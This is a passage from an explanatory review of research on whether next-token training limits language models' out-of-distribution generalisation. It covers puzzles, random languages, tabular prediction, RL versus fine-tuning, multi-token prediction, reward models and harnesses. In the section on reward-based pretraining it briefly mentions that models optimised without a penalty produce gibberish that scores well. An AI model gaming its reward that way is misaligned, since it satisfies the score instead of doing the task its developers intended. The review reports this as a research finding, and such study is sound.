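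Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to have solved the problem when it came out in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published it. But its accuracy collapsed on a very similar problem, with both an Alice and a Bob, that they had not yet published. They suspect the original problem had leaked into the training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original produced the same pattern, so a leak could explain the result, though this doesn't show that one occurred. A leak into post-training data seems more likely than one into pre-training data, because the model came out only a month after the problem was published.

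Reasoning models did better on average, but many still depended heavily on the exact numbers. The table compares their scores on MATH-500, a set of hard school mathematics problems, with their scores on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings:

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

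Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged more than 70% on this and two harder puzzles, and their scores varied little between versions, though leakage could have helped them. All of these models are now old. The study used only four to six versions of each problem and didn't measure which numbers were rarer in training text. Its results are good evidence that these models were brittle, but weaker evidence that unfamiliarity was the cause.

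Models make some errors because they are too familiar with a similar problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models without extended reasoning and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. This failure resembles the one in the "answer plus one" test, in which a prompt fits two rules and the model follows the wrong one.

### Randomly generated languages

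It is hard to be sure that a puzzle about siblings is new to a model. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) instead uses rules picked at random from a large set. Each rule determines which strings of a's, b's and c's belong to a language, and a machine with only three internal states can apply it. For example, a string might belong if it has an even number of a's.

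In one task, the model was given 30 strings from the language and had to complete a new one. In the other, a 1 or 0 after each letter showed whether the string so far belonged to the language, and the model had to predict the last mark. If strings must contain an even number of a's, "a0 b0 a1 c1 a" should continue with 0, because it contains three a's.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-grams, which are very simple predictors. To predict the last mark, a 6-gram looks for earlier places where the same five symbols occurred and copies what usually followed. The table gives average accuracy:

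| Method | Completing a string | Predicting the last mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every possible rule | 100% | 96% |
| 6-gram | 92% | 94% |
| 2-gram | 83% | 75% |
| Best language model | 83% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 89% (Qwen 2.5-7B) |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-5, told how the rules work (best prompt) | 88% | 97% |

No language model beat a 4-gram on either task without being told about the rules. But when the prompt explained that the language had a three-state rule, GPT-5 matched exhaustive search at predicting the last mark. The particular rule was still new to GPT-5, so it could apply a rule of this kind to unfamiliar strings but had struggled to work out what kind of rule to look for. The n-gram programs don't have this difficulty because someone wrote them for the task. The explanation helped less with completing strings, where GPT-5 still did slightly worse than a 4-gram.

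These results are poor evidence against next-token training. Chat models were generally worse than others at predicting the last mark. For example, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 scored 88% and the chat version 67%. Models that weren't designed for reasoning also did worse when asked to think step by step. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Transformers trained on languages of this kind learned new ones from examples better than n-grams did. The architecture can therefore do the task, and ordinary chatbots seem to lack suitable training data or a prompt that points them to the right kind of rule.

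### Tables with many columns

Simple statistical programs are often used to predict a category from a table of numbers. For example, a program might receive the blood pressure, age and cholesterol of 200 patients, along with whether each has heart disease, and then have to predict which of another 50 patients have it. Language models are bad at this. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested five possible reasons, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. The model received the whole table in one prompt and had to answer without running code.

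| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The categories overlap | Move them apart until they no longer overlap | The model still got only about 40% of the way from guessing the commonest category to full accuracy |
| Plain text hides the columns | Add the right answer as one of the columns | Scores at or near 100%, even with 60 columns |
| Long decimals are confusing | Round to one, four or eight places | No effect |
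| There are too many cases at once | Ask for half or a quarter of them at a time | No effect |
| There are too many columns | Spread the same data over more columns | Accuracy fell |

One test varied the number of columns without changing the problem much, by replacing the original columns with random mixtures of them. The clearest version starts with points in two dimensions and turns them into tables with up to 64 columns. Each new column is a weighted sum of the two original coordinates, so the extra columns add no information. As the number of columns grew, the language model's accuracy dropped quickly, while all eight standard statistical methods did as well as before or better.

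With two columns, the model agreed on 91% of points with a program that gives each new point the category of its nearest neighbour. With more columns, none of the 252 standard programs that Garnelo and Czarnecki tried closely matched the model's answers. The best agreed on only 65% of answers, and adding random guessing to the programs hardly improved this.

The researchers also checked for memorised data by removing every example of one category from the prompt. A program that learned only from the prompt could never give that category as an answer. Claude gave it correctly almost every time on two famous datasets, one on irises and one on breast cancer, so it must have known them already. The researchers excluded such datasets wherever memorisation could be mistaken for skill.

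This is good evidence that the number of columns matters for this model, but it doesn't show why. Garnelo and Czarnecki say they have no theory linking this result to the Transformer architecture or next-token training. They tested a second model only in two dimensions, and Garnelo's company develops a rival kind of model for tables. A chatbot that can run code can avoid the problem by using one of the standard programs.

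### Easy questions and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested newer models on 136 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as counting mugs in a picture, following arrows or sorting words. Each question was grouped with three close variants into a family of four prompts, making 544 prompts in total. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each model and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right on four attempts each, which is 16 correct answers in a row.

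| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and procedures | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Part of the drop occurs because small chances of error add up over repeated tries. A model with an independent 2.2% chance of error on each try would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, at 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it usually got wrong.

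Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its variants. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, but the other three prompts combined produced only 11 failures. This suggests that the models usually had the required ability but some detail of the prompt or picture made them fail, much as the exact numbers did in the Alice puzzle.

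Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Only 8% came from giving the familiar answer to a changed question or accepting a false premise. Turning Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort up from low to high raised its score for getting all 16 right from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Most of the remaining failures are therefore weak evidence about what a model learns from predicting text.

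The questions aren't a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Individual testers without calculators or other aids got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores on the full set. Nobody tested the same people repeatedly on the variants, so it is unclear how consistent they would have been.

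### New results in mathematics and physics

GPT-6 Astra, which gave 16 right answers in a row on 83% of these easy families, also got 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) used well-defined, unpublished problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Each problem cost under $3 on average. Several answers first marked as wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

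In mathematics, AI has solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples can sometimes be found by searching through many cases, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so they don't account for the increase. Kelly and colleagues mention two of the year's advances, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, both with proofs that a computer can check.

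Whether these tasks are OOD depends on whether we compare their statements or their solutions with the training data. Statements of famous problems are common in mathematical writing, and djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. But the proofs can't have been in the training text if nobody had found them. The physics problems had new statements and new solutions.

The individual steps may be much more familiar than the task as a whole. Most proofs apply known techniques to new objects, and a physics calculation may combine a standard approximation with a standard integral. The bound by Liang and colleagues covers new chains of familiar steps, but it is useful only if the model makes almost no mistakes on any step. A system can also succeed by trying many times if it has a checker that recognises a correct proof.

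Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model chooses each one correctly with 90% probability. About one attempt in 200 will succeed, so 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce a proof. If the model is right only half the time at each step, about one attempt in 10¹⁵ will succeed, and no realistic amount of search will help. Search can therefore make up for occasional mistakes, but the model still needs good judgement about what to do next in a situation that no text describes. That is a form of OOD generalisation, even if every technique in the proof is old.

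Some results probably depend on search more than others. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The physics answers cost too little for a search on that scale. The models' success in both cases rules out the view that a model whose training started with next-token prediction can only repeat solutions from its training text. It isn't evidence that next-token training alone would have been enough, because the models had also had RL on reasoning tasks.

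### Rarity and difficulty

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished online essay, proposes that a model succeeds at a task only when its training data contains similar enough tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. For example, a person might be somewhat better at chess than at "chmess", a version with slightly different rules, but the gap should be much larger for a model.

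Testing this requires separate measures of rarity and difficulty. The cipher experiment comes close, since shifts of 12 and 13 take the same steps but 13 is far more common. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a later study in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but worse on others. Rarity clearly affected these older models' performance when difficulty was constant.

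*Humanity's First Exam* provides some evidence that tasks people find difficult are often not the ones models find difficult. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among people's best tasks, but models were weak at both. Nobody measured how rare each kind of question was in the training data, so the results don't support rarity as a better predictor, and perceptual difficulty could explain them just as well.

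Rarity alone doesn't explain several results. GPT-5 improved from 84% to 97% on random languages after it was given an explanation, even though this didn't make the particular rule any more common. The prompts in *Strategy-Induct* helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. Knowing the procedure can thus partly make up for rarity. Claude Opus 4.6 could classify new sets of random points with two columns but not with 64. The rarity of wide tables in text may not fully account for this failure, since the model could still find and copy a column from a table with 60.

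The essay allows for some of this by saying that a model can succeed at a rare task if the task can be divided into common ones. Its example is a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia. The optimistic version of the shared-feature account makes nearly the same prediction. But this exception makes the essay's theory hard to test. If a model proves an old conjecture, a defender of the theory can say that the proof consisted of common parts, and if the model fails, that some part was rare. Testing the theory requires a way to identify a task's parts and measure how rare they are before anyone tries the task.

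Models seem to start failing at a lower level of difficulty when a task is rare. The letter-counting model eventually failed in both formats, but it could count 89 letters with commas and only 19 with section signs, the rarer format. OpenAI's o1 handled rare tasks about as well as common ones until the tasks became harder. As models improve, many rare tasks become easy enough for them, so rarity alone predicts failure less well.

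### Why these tests can't isolate next-token training

McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training task, the training text and the use of a neural network together, so their results don't show that next-token prediction, rather than some other way of learning from Internet text, caused the failures. A model trained to fill in blanks in the same text would also learn which words are common, and might make similar errors on ciphers. Testers can't check this directly because they have no second version of a commercial chatbot that differs only in its training loss.

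A failure in a finished chatbot may come from post-training. McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside because pre-training made up most of the training, a reasonable assumption in 2023 but less so for models with extensive RL. When they tested o1, they couldn't tell whether probability affected the model while it generated text or while it chose between lines of reasoning. In counting experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues, fine-tuning on data unrelated to counting changed which kinds of item a model counted badly.

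The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek developed from V3. R1 did far better on the later Alice puzzles, which shows that further training can reduce the failures without a new architecture or training from scratch. It does not show what caused the failures, because later training could correct a weakness that came from the data, the objective or both. Experiments that change the training signal directly are better evidence of how RL affects generalisation.

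## What happens when the training signal is changed

If next-token training causes poor OOD generalisation, a model with the same data and architecture but a different training signal should do better on unfamiliar inputs. Few experiments come close to this comparison. Those that change the prediction task usually keep the training text but often add new parts to the network. RL changes the text as well, because the model learns from its own answers, and it nearly always starts from a model already trained on next-token prediction.

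### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the next-token loss and adds a loss for tokens further ahead. After "The soup was", an ordinary model predicts "too". A model with one extra output head, a small add-on that makes its own prediction, also has to predict "hot" before it has seen "too". With K extra heads, the total is

loss = next-token loss + λ × (average loss of the K extra heads)

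where λ sets how much the extra predictions count. The hope, set out in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), is that they reward features that teacher forcing neglects. In the path-star task, for example, a model that has to name a later node without seeing the earlier ones can't just look up the next link.

Multi-token prediction is already common. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it, so several leading open models never had a pure next-token objective. Part of the appeal is speed, because the extra heads can draft several tokens with little compute and the main model then checks them all at once.

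The direct evidence on generalisation comes from small tasks. Models trained with Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless method solved some of the easier star-graph tasks that ordinarily trained models could not. Gloeckle and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained small models on polynomial arithmetic. Training them to predict several tokens at once helped on problems with more operations than any in training, although accuracy stayed low. Both comparisons kept the data and nearly all of the network the same, so they nearly isolate the effect of the objective. They suggest that the next-token objective was partly responsible for the failures on those tasks.

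More prediction targets can also do harm. Zhang and Chen's two-hop models did better when the loss covered only the answer, and Teoh found that standard multi-token training interferes with next-token learning. Suppose the extra head gives "hot" a probability of 0.05 after "The soup was", and the main model gives it 0.30 once it has also seen "too". When "hot" comes next, the gradient on its score in the extra head is

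0.05 − 1 = (0.05 − 0.30) + (0.30 − 1) = −0.25 − 0.70

The −0.25 pulls the extra head towards the main model's better-informed prediction. The −0.70 is the main model's error on this word, and much of it is noise, since another writer might have chosen "salty". Teoh's method removes this noisy part from the updates to the extra heads and the main network. It gave a lower next-token loss and higher accuracy on standard tests than ordinary multi-token prediction at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion weights.

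That result comes from comparing two kinds of multi-token prediction on ordinary benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about OOD inputs. Still, it means a disappointing result from the standard method isn't good evidence that predicting further ahead is useless. The noise should matter less on the path-star task, where the main model predicts the later nodes almost perfectly and the second term is close to zero.

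Multi-token prediction doesn't remove compounding errors either. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that when a model writes in blocks of several tokens, a small error in an early block changes the input for all the later ones.

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, survey a much wider range of methods. Some models write a plan before the text, some reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and some start from noise and refine a whole passage at once. They attribute many weaknesses of language models, including poor planning and accumulated errors, to next-token prediction. But they count Mamba and recurrent networks among the alternatives, which are usually trained to predict the next token too. They also cite evidence that the internal states of ordinary Transformers already contain information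 about tokens two or three places ahead. Much of their case therefore concerns how models generate text or how they are built, rather than the loss used to train them.

### Training on perturbed text

A prompt rarely matches any training text exactly. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes preparing models for this by changing the text before each prediction. A program picks some words at random and inserts synonyms for them at random positions. "The soup was too" might become "The soup broth was too", and the model still has to predict "hot". The program makes the same kind of change when the model is in use, whereas ordinary data augmentation alters only the training text.

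For each true token, training raises the average of log p(true token | perturbed text) over several perturbed versions. This average is a lower bound on the theoretical objective, which is the log of the average probability. If two versions give "hot" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the log of the average is −1.20, while the average of the logs is −1.50. The average of the logs is lower when the versions disagree, so training on it pushes the model harder to predict well from every version.

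Cen and colleagues prove that a perturbed model extrapolates if the underlying model already does or if the perturbations suit the task. Roughly, a suitable perturbation turns an unfamiliar text into one the model can continue correctly. In their experiments on artificial and real text, the method consistently improved predictions for texts outside the training data and stayed competitive on familiar ones.

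Given the theorem, the hard part is choosing the perturbation. Extra synonyms rarely change what should follow a remark about soup, but an extra digit changes the answer to a sum, and an extra "a" changes how many b's should follow "abaa". The method assumes that small changes of wording don't matter, so it should help more with rare wording than with longer sums or new rules.

This is an indirect test of next-token training, because the model still learns from the log-probability of the true next token, and the program that supplies synonyms adds outside knowledge about which words mean the same thing. If anything, the result suggests that developers can improve out-of-distribution predictions without giving up next-token prediction.

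### How RL can promote a rare method

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which next-token training seems to fail and RL quickly succeeds. The task, parity, is to decide whether a list of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples give only the answer, while others give the running parity after each bit. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the short solution is "odd" and the long one is "odd, odd, even, odd".

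Learning to compute the parity of 50 bits in a single step is extremely hard for a neural network, but learning to update a running parity is easy. The researchers trained Transformers from scratch on a mixture of long solutions, which update the parity one bit at a time, and short ones, which give only the answer. When 75% of the solutions were long, next-token training soon produced perfect answers. When only 25% were long, models that always chose the most likely token when generating an answer still did no better than chance after nearly 13 million training examples.

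Simple arithmetic explains why the dividing line was at about one third. Suppose a quarter of the solutions are long and the list starts with a 1. Every long solution then starts with "odd". The model can't predict the short answers, so it splits their probability evenly between "odd" and "even". An opening "odd" has a probability of 0.25 from long solutions and 0.375 from short ones. After writing it, the model gives stopping a probability of 0.375/0.625, or 60%, so it stops. Its answer is then the parity of the first bit, which matches the parity of the whole list half the time. If more than a third of the solutions are long, continuing becomes more likely than stopping.

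The model had learned the general method but rarely used it. When it sampled from its predictions instead of always taking the most likely token, it wrote a long, correct solution about a quarter of the time.

Because of this difference, RL makes long solutions more common. In one of the algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tested, the model writes many solutions, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. All the long solutions survive but only half of the short ones, so each round doubles the ratio of long to short. In an idealised calculation, long solutions grow from 25% of the total to 40% after one round and 57% after two. Starting from 1%, they would need six rounds to pass one third. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting ratio of short to long solutions. In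 the Transformer experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after RL on a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in pre-training, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50.

This is an advantage for RL, but it's weak evidence against the next-token loss. The algorithm in the previous paragraph trains on the surviving solutions with that same loss, so the improvement comes from a change in the data. The success with 75% long solutions suggests that removing short solutions from the original training set should work too. The test lists also came from the same source as the training lists, so there was no OOD shift. And RL sometimes failed when the researchers started it before the model had learned enough from the long examples.

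The experiment helps clarify the shared-feature account. The model still had the general circuit, but the common format kept the model from using it. The pessimistic version of the account predicts that the format would displace the circuit. Some chatbot failures on rare tasks could have the same cause as the failure in this experiment, and those should be relatively easy to fix.

### When RL has nothing to reinforce

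The parity models already wrote correct solutions some of the time. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, ask what happens when a model almost never does. GRPO is a widely used RL algorithm that generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best possible result under this penalty is

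odds of a correct answer after RL = e^(1/β) × odds before RL

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the multiplier is 1,000. A question that the starting model gets right 10% of the time rises to 99%, and one that it gets right once in a thousand attempts rises to 50%. One that it gets right once in a million attempts reaches only 0.1%, and one that it never gets right stays at zero.

The formula treats each question separately, which makes the limit look firmer than it is. In a real network, training on easy questions changes weights the network also uses for hard ones. Its success rate on a hard question can therefore rise from one in a million before RL ever rewards a correct answer to it, though experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

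Ni and colleagues tested it on Transformers with 45 million weights, which they trained from scratch to transform short strings. One operation replaced each symbol according to a fixed map, and the other rotated the string by one place. Each model had 67 million pre-training examples, 2,000 fine-tuning examples and 1,000 examples for RL. The researchers varied how many examples of the test task they put into pre-training:

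| Test task | Ordinary training tasks | Result with no test-task examples in pre-training | Result with some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | One or two steps | Complete failure, even after RL | Accuracy up by 8% to 39% |
| One step | Two or three steps | RL on one-step problems added 6% | RL added up to 36% |
| Seven characters | Five or six characters | 0%, even after RL | RL added up to 21% |
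| A new set of symbols | The original symbols | 0%, even after RL | RL added up to 30% |
| One operation, then the other | The same operation twice | 0%, even after RL | 75% before RL, which added up to 10% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that RL sharpens what pre-training has already taught and doesn't help otherwise. The one-step result is an exception, because RL improved the models on one-step problems even though they had seen none in pre-training. They had carried out single steps as parts of longer problems, and RL could build on that.

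The other failures are informative but rather extreme. The training data did not show how the new symbols corresponded to the old ones, so no learner could have got the new symbols right at first. When the test task makes up 2.5% of pre-training, the model has seen over a million examples of it, which is a lot for a task the paper still counts as OOD.

Larger pre-trained models may be less restricted. RL can teach them to combine operations they already know, and to extend this to longer combinations, if the RL problems require combining operations. Ni and colleagues also used composite problems in RL, but models pre-trained without any never produced a correct answer for RL to reinforce.

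Ni and colleagues also applied GRPO to existing models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2% on a mathematics test and 5.2% on a test about drugs, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4% on the mathematics test and 16.7% on the drug test. Different pre-training could explain the contrast, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Does fine-tuning memorise while RL generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, and the prompt stated the rule. RL improved accuracy under the new rule, while SFT reduced it. The researchers still needed some SFT before RL to get the model to answer in the right format.

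*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reports a similar advantage on tests that combine familiar parts in new ways. Its fine-tuned models tended to overfit the most frequent combinations in the training data, much as the pessimistic version of the shared-feature account predicts.

But better fine-tuning data can remove much of the gap. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces a large part of the failure on tasks like the card game to training prompts that always gave the same instructions. If a king is worth 10 in every example, a model can ignore the instruction giving that value without increasing its training loss. Fine-tuned models handled new instructions much better after training on varied ones, and worked solutions helped them with harder problems. In Tong and colleagues' route experiments, too, RL never beat the best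 supervised model.

The data can't fully explain the difference, though, because RL did better in the card game with the same fixed rule. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason. They trained copies of the same base model on identical data, some with RL and some with supervised fine-tuning, and compared their internal features. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, which then stopped changing. RL made smaller, more gradual changes and kept most of the base model's features.

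Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that the RL model answered correctly but the base model did not. They found a small set of features that mattered across many tasks. Disabling these features made the RL model generalise significantly worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its answers. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation. The results also fit the parity experiment, because the base model seems to have had useful features that it didn't use enough.

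This is one of the closest comparisons of fine-tuning and RL, since both used the same base model and training data. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because fine-tuning pushes a model towards somebody else's wording, while RL reinforces answers the model was already fairly likely to give. Some of RL's advantage may come from changing the model less, which a developer could also achieve by fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

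Reinforcement learning often generalises better than fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations, but it isn't clear that it beats fine-tuning on varied and well-explained ones.

### Rewards from the start

RL after next-token training may come too late to correct any flaws in reasoning that the model has already learned. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting Internet text traps models in a "local minimum" of reasoning, which small changes can't get them out of. They propose that models first learn to reason through RL instead of next-token prediction.

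Han and colleagues draw their main analogy from two DeepMind programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players and then improved through reinforcement learning (RL). AlphaZero started from random play, used only RL and became stronger than AlphaGo. The two programs differed in other ways too, so Han and colleagues ran their own experiment on a small 9×9 board. A player trained only with RL won every game against one trained only to predict the moves of 100 top players. Against players that had both kinds of training, it won 66% of games when their RL included a weak penalty for departing from the move-predicting player's choices, and 92% when the penalty was strong.

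Those last two figures suggest that the penalty caused much of the handicap. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of player could end up equally good. They reply that developers can't drop the penalty for language models, because the models then tend to produce gibberish that scores well. That is a fair point about current practice, but it means the Go result is evidence about imitation combined with a penalty, not about imitation alone.

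They also tested six language models, all now out of date, on simple programs in two deliberately awkward programming languages, with the rules and some examples in the prompt. The models averaged 12% in one and 29% in the other, Befunge. With ten examples, OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL, wrote correct Befunge programs for printing two-letter words 93% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o, and neither model ever solved the two harder tasks. Han and colleagues' claim that o1 was vastly better than the rest therefore can't be true of Befunge.

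Part of the argument is about data. Han and colleagues say that a model is more likely to learn multiplication from "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12" than from "3 × 4 = 12". This is plausible and agrees with what Liang and colleagues found about written-out steps, but a next-token predictor could learn from the longer version just as well. RL is one way to produce such text when nobody has written it.

The practical objection to RL is that it needs some successes to reinforce. A beginner at Go who plays at random against another beginner wins about half the time, but a language model that picks at random from 40,000 tokens has one chance in about 10²³ of writing a particular five-token answer. Han and colleagues recognise this and propose starting with artificial tasks that use very few tokens, then gradually making the tasks more like language. Whether reasoning learned this way would carry over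 to ordinary text is a question about OOD generalisation. The evidence from Ni and colleagues is discouraging, because their models couldn't transfer even a simple operation to a new set of symbols.

The successes of RL-trained models in mathematics and physics also weaken the case against next-token training. Developers gave those models next-token training first, and even if this trapped them in a local minimum, they could still prove new theorems. Reward-based pre-training might work better, but nobody has trained a comparable general-purpose model that way.

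### Reward models and surface cues

Many tasks have no checker that can mark an answer right or wrong, so developers train a reward model to score answers instead. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two kinds, which differ only in how they calculate the score:

explicit reward = weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state after reading the answer

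implicit reward = β × log (probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training)

Each training example is a pair of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. Both kinds of reward model start from the same language model and minimise the same loss, −log σ(reward of the better answer − reward of the worse answer), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This comparison comes closer than any other in this area to changing only one thing.

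Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, starting from six language models. They then tested whether the reward models still ranked answers correctly after the answers were reworded or translated. The explicit models usually did better on these answers, and also did better on familiar ones. On the new domains of mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

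An analysis of the gradients explains why implicit models handle rewording poorly. Suppose the training data ranks "The soup was delicious" above "The soup was awful". An implicit model learns this by making the token "delicious" more likely. Because the probabilities at each position add up to one, this can make "tasty" less likely, and an equally good answer may then get a lower reward. An explicit model instead changes how it scores an internal state, so if "delicious" and "tasty" lead to similar states, the reward for both goes up.

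Razin and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that requires finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Implicit models told correct trips from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but never wrote a correct trip.

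This is good evidence that computing a score from token probabilities encourages models to rely on surface features. It matters for chatbots because a common way to train them on pairs of answers uses the implicit formula. But neither kind of model learned its preferences from next-token loss, and the result is reversed on new domains. The finding therefore supports the complaint about token prediction only for changes of wording, not for unfamiliar inputs in general.

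Post-training data can introduce surface cues too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers assemble this data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each dataset has accidental patterns, such as a particular format or way of phrasing questions, and a model may learn to switch behaviour when it meets the pattern. For example, a model can reject a true statement because the question has the same form as those used to teach it to correct mistakes. These shortcuts, like brightness in the cat and dog pictures, come from how people put the data together, so changing the loss would probably not remove them, but mixing formats and behaviours more evenly might.

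### Making each call look familiar

Developers can also change what the model sees and leave the training objective alone. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores a long prompt outside the model. The model writes short programs to inspect the prompt, cut it into pieces and call a copy of itself on each piece. The system could handle inputs up to a hundred times longer than the model could normally read.

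In July 2026, Zhang and Khattab turned this into a claim about generalisation in the post *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*. A harness is the software around a model that decides what goes into each call and what happens to the output. They argue that a good harness can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of calls that each look like something from the training data. In *RLM Code*, shashikant86 explains the two parts of the method. The main model is given a variable that holds the documents, not the documents themselves. Answers from the smaller calls also go into variables, so they don't fill up the main model's prompt.

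Suppose the task is to count the emails that contain a link. The main model writes a program that splits the emails into batches, uses a copy of the model to count the emails with links in each batch, and adds up the results. The program hardly changes if there are 32 batches instead of 4, or if the task is to count negative product reviews.

According to maeste's newsletter summary of the results, a model trained in this harness on short tasks also worked on tasks 8 to 32 times longer. It also transferred to a different domain, provided the tasks had the same underlying structure. The same kind of model without the harness didn't improve on those tests, even as its training reward went up. The architecture and objective were the same in both cases, so the gain must come from how the harness presents the task. Ben Burtenshaw reproduced part of this result with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which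 trained on inputs of 32,000 tokens and then handled inputs of 256,000.

A harness is meant to supply the familiar steps that Liang and colleagues' theorem requires. Tong and colleagues' model could often solve both halves of a long route that it couldn't solve whole, which shows the potential benefit of splitting a problem. But someone who already knew the right route chose the halfway point. A harness has to find a good place to split the problem by itself, which is sometimes most of the work of solving it.

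A harness could also carry over the wrong strategy. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, tested this with two tasks that look alike. Adding the counts from each batch of emails gives the right answer to "How many emails meet this condition?" but not to "How many different people sent these emails?", because anyone who appears in two batches is counted twice. Hurley expected a model trained for the harness to make this mistake more often than the original model, but both models made it in 3 of 26 attempts. A separate measure based on accuracy seemed to show some harm, but it moved from −0.08 to −0.46 when only the random seed changed. With 13 pairs of problems, the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

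Other tests have been less favourable to harnesses. Zhang's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* discusses long reasoning problems on which recursive models reportedly did worse, in most cases, than the same models without a harness. The benchmark's developers concluded that the models would need training for this kind of problem, but Zhang doubted this. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* found that dividing a task into more pieces can lower the final success rate even when it improves the individual steps. Harnesses that planned only the first few steps and left the rest to the model sometimes did better than those that planned everything.

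## How efficiently models and people learn to generalise

A harness can help a model reuse what it has learned, but the model still needed an enormous amount of text to learn it. People get by with far less, and critics often take this as evidence that next-token training is an inefficient route to generalisation. "Efficient" has at least three meanings in this argument:

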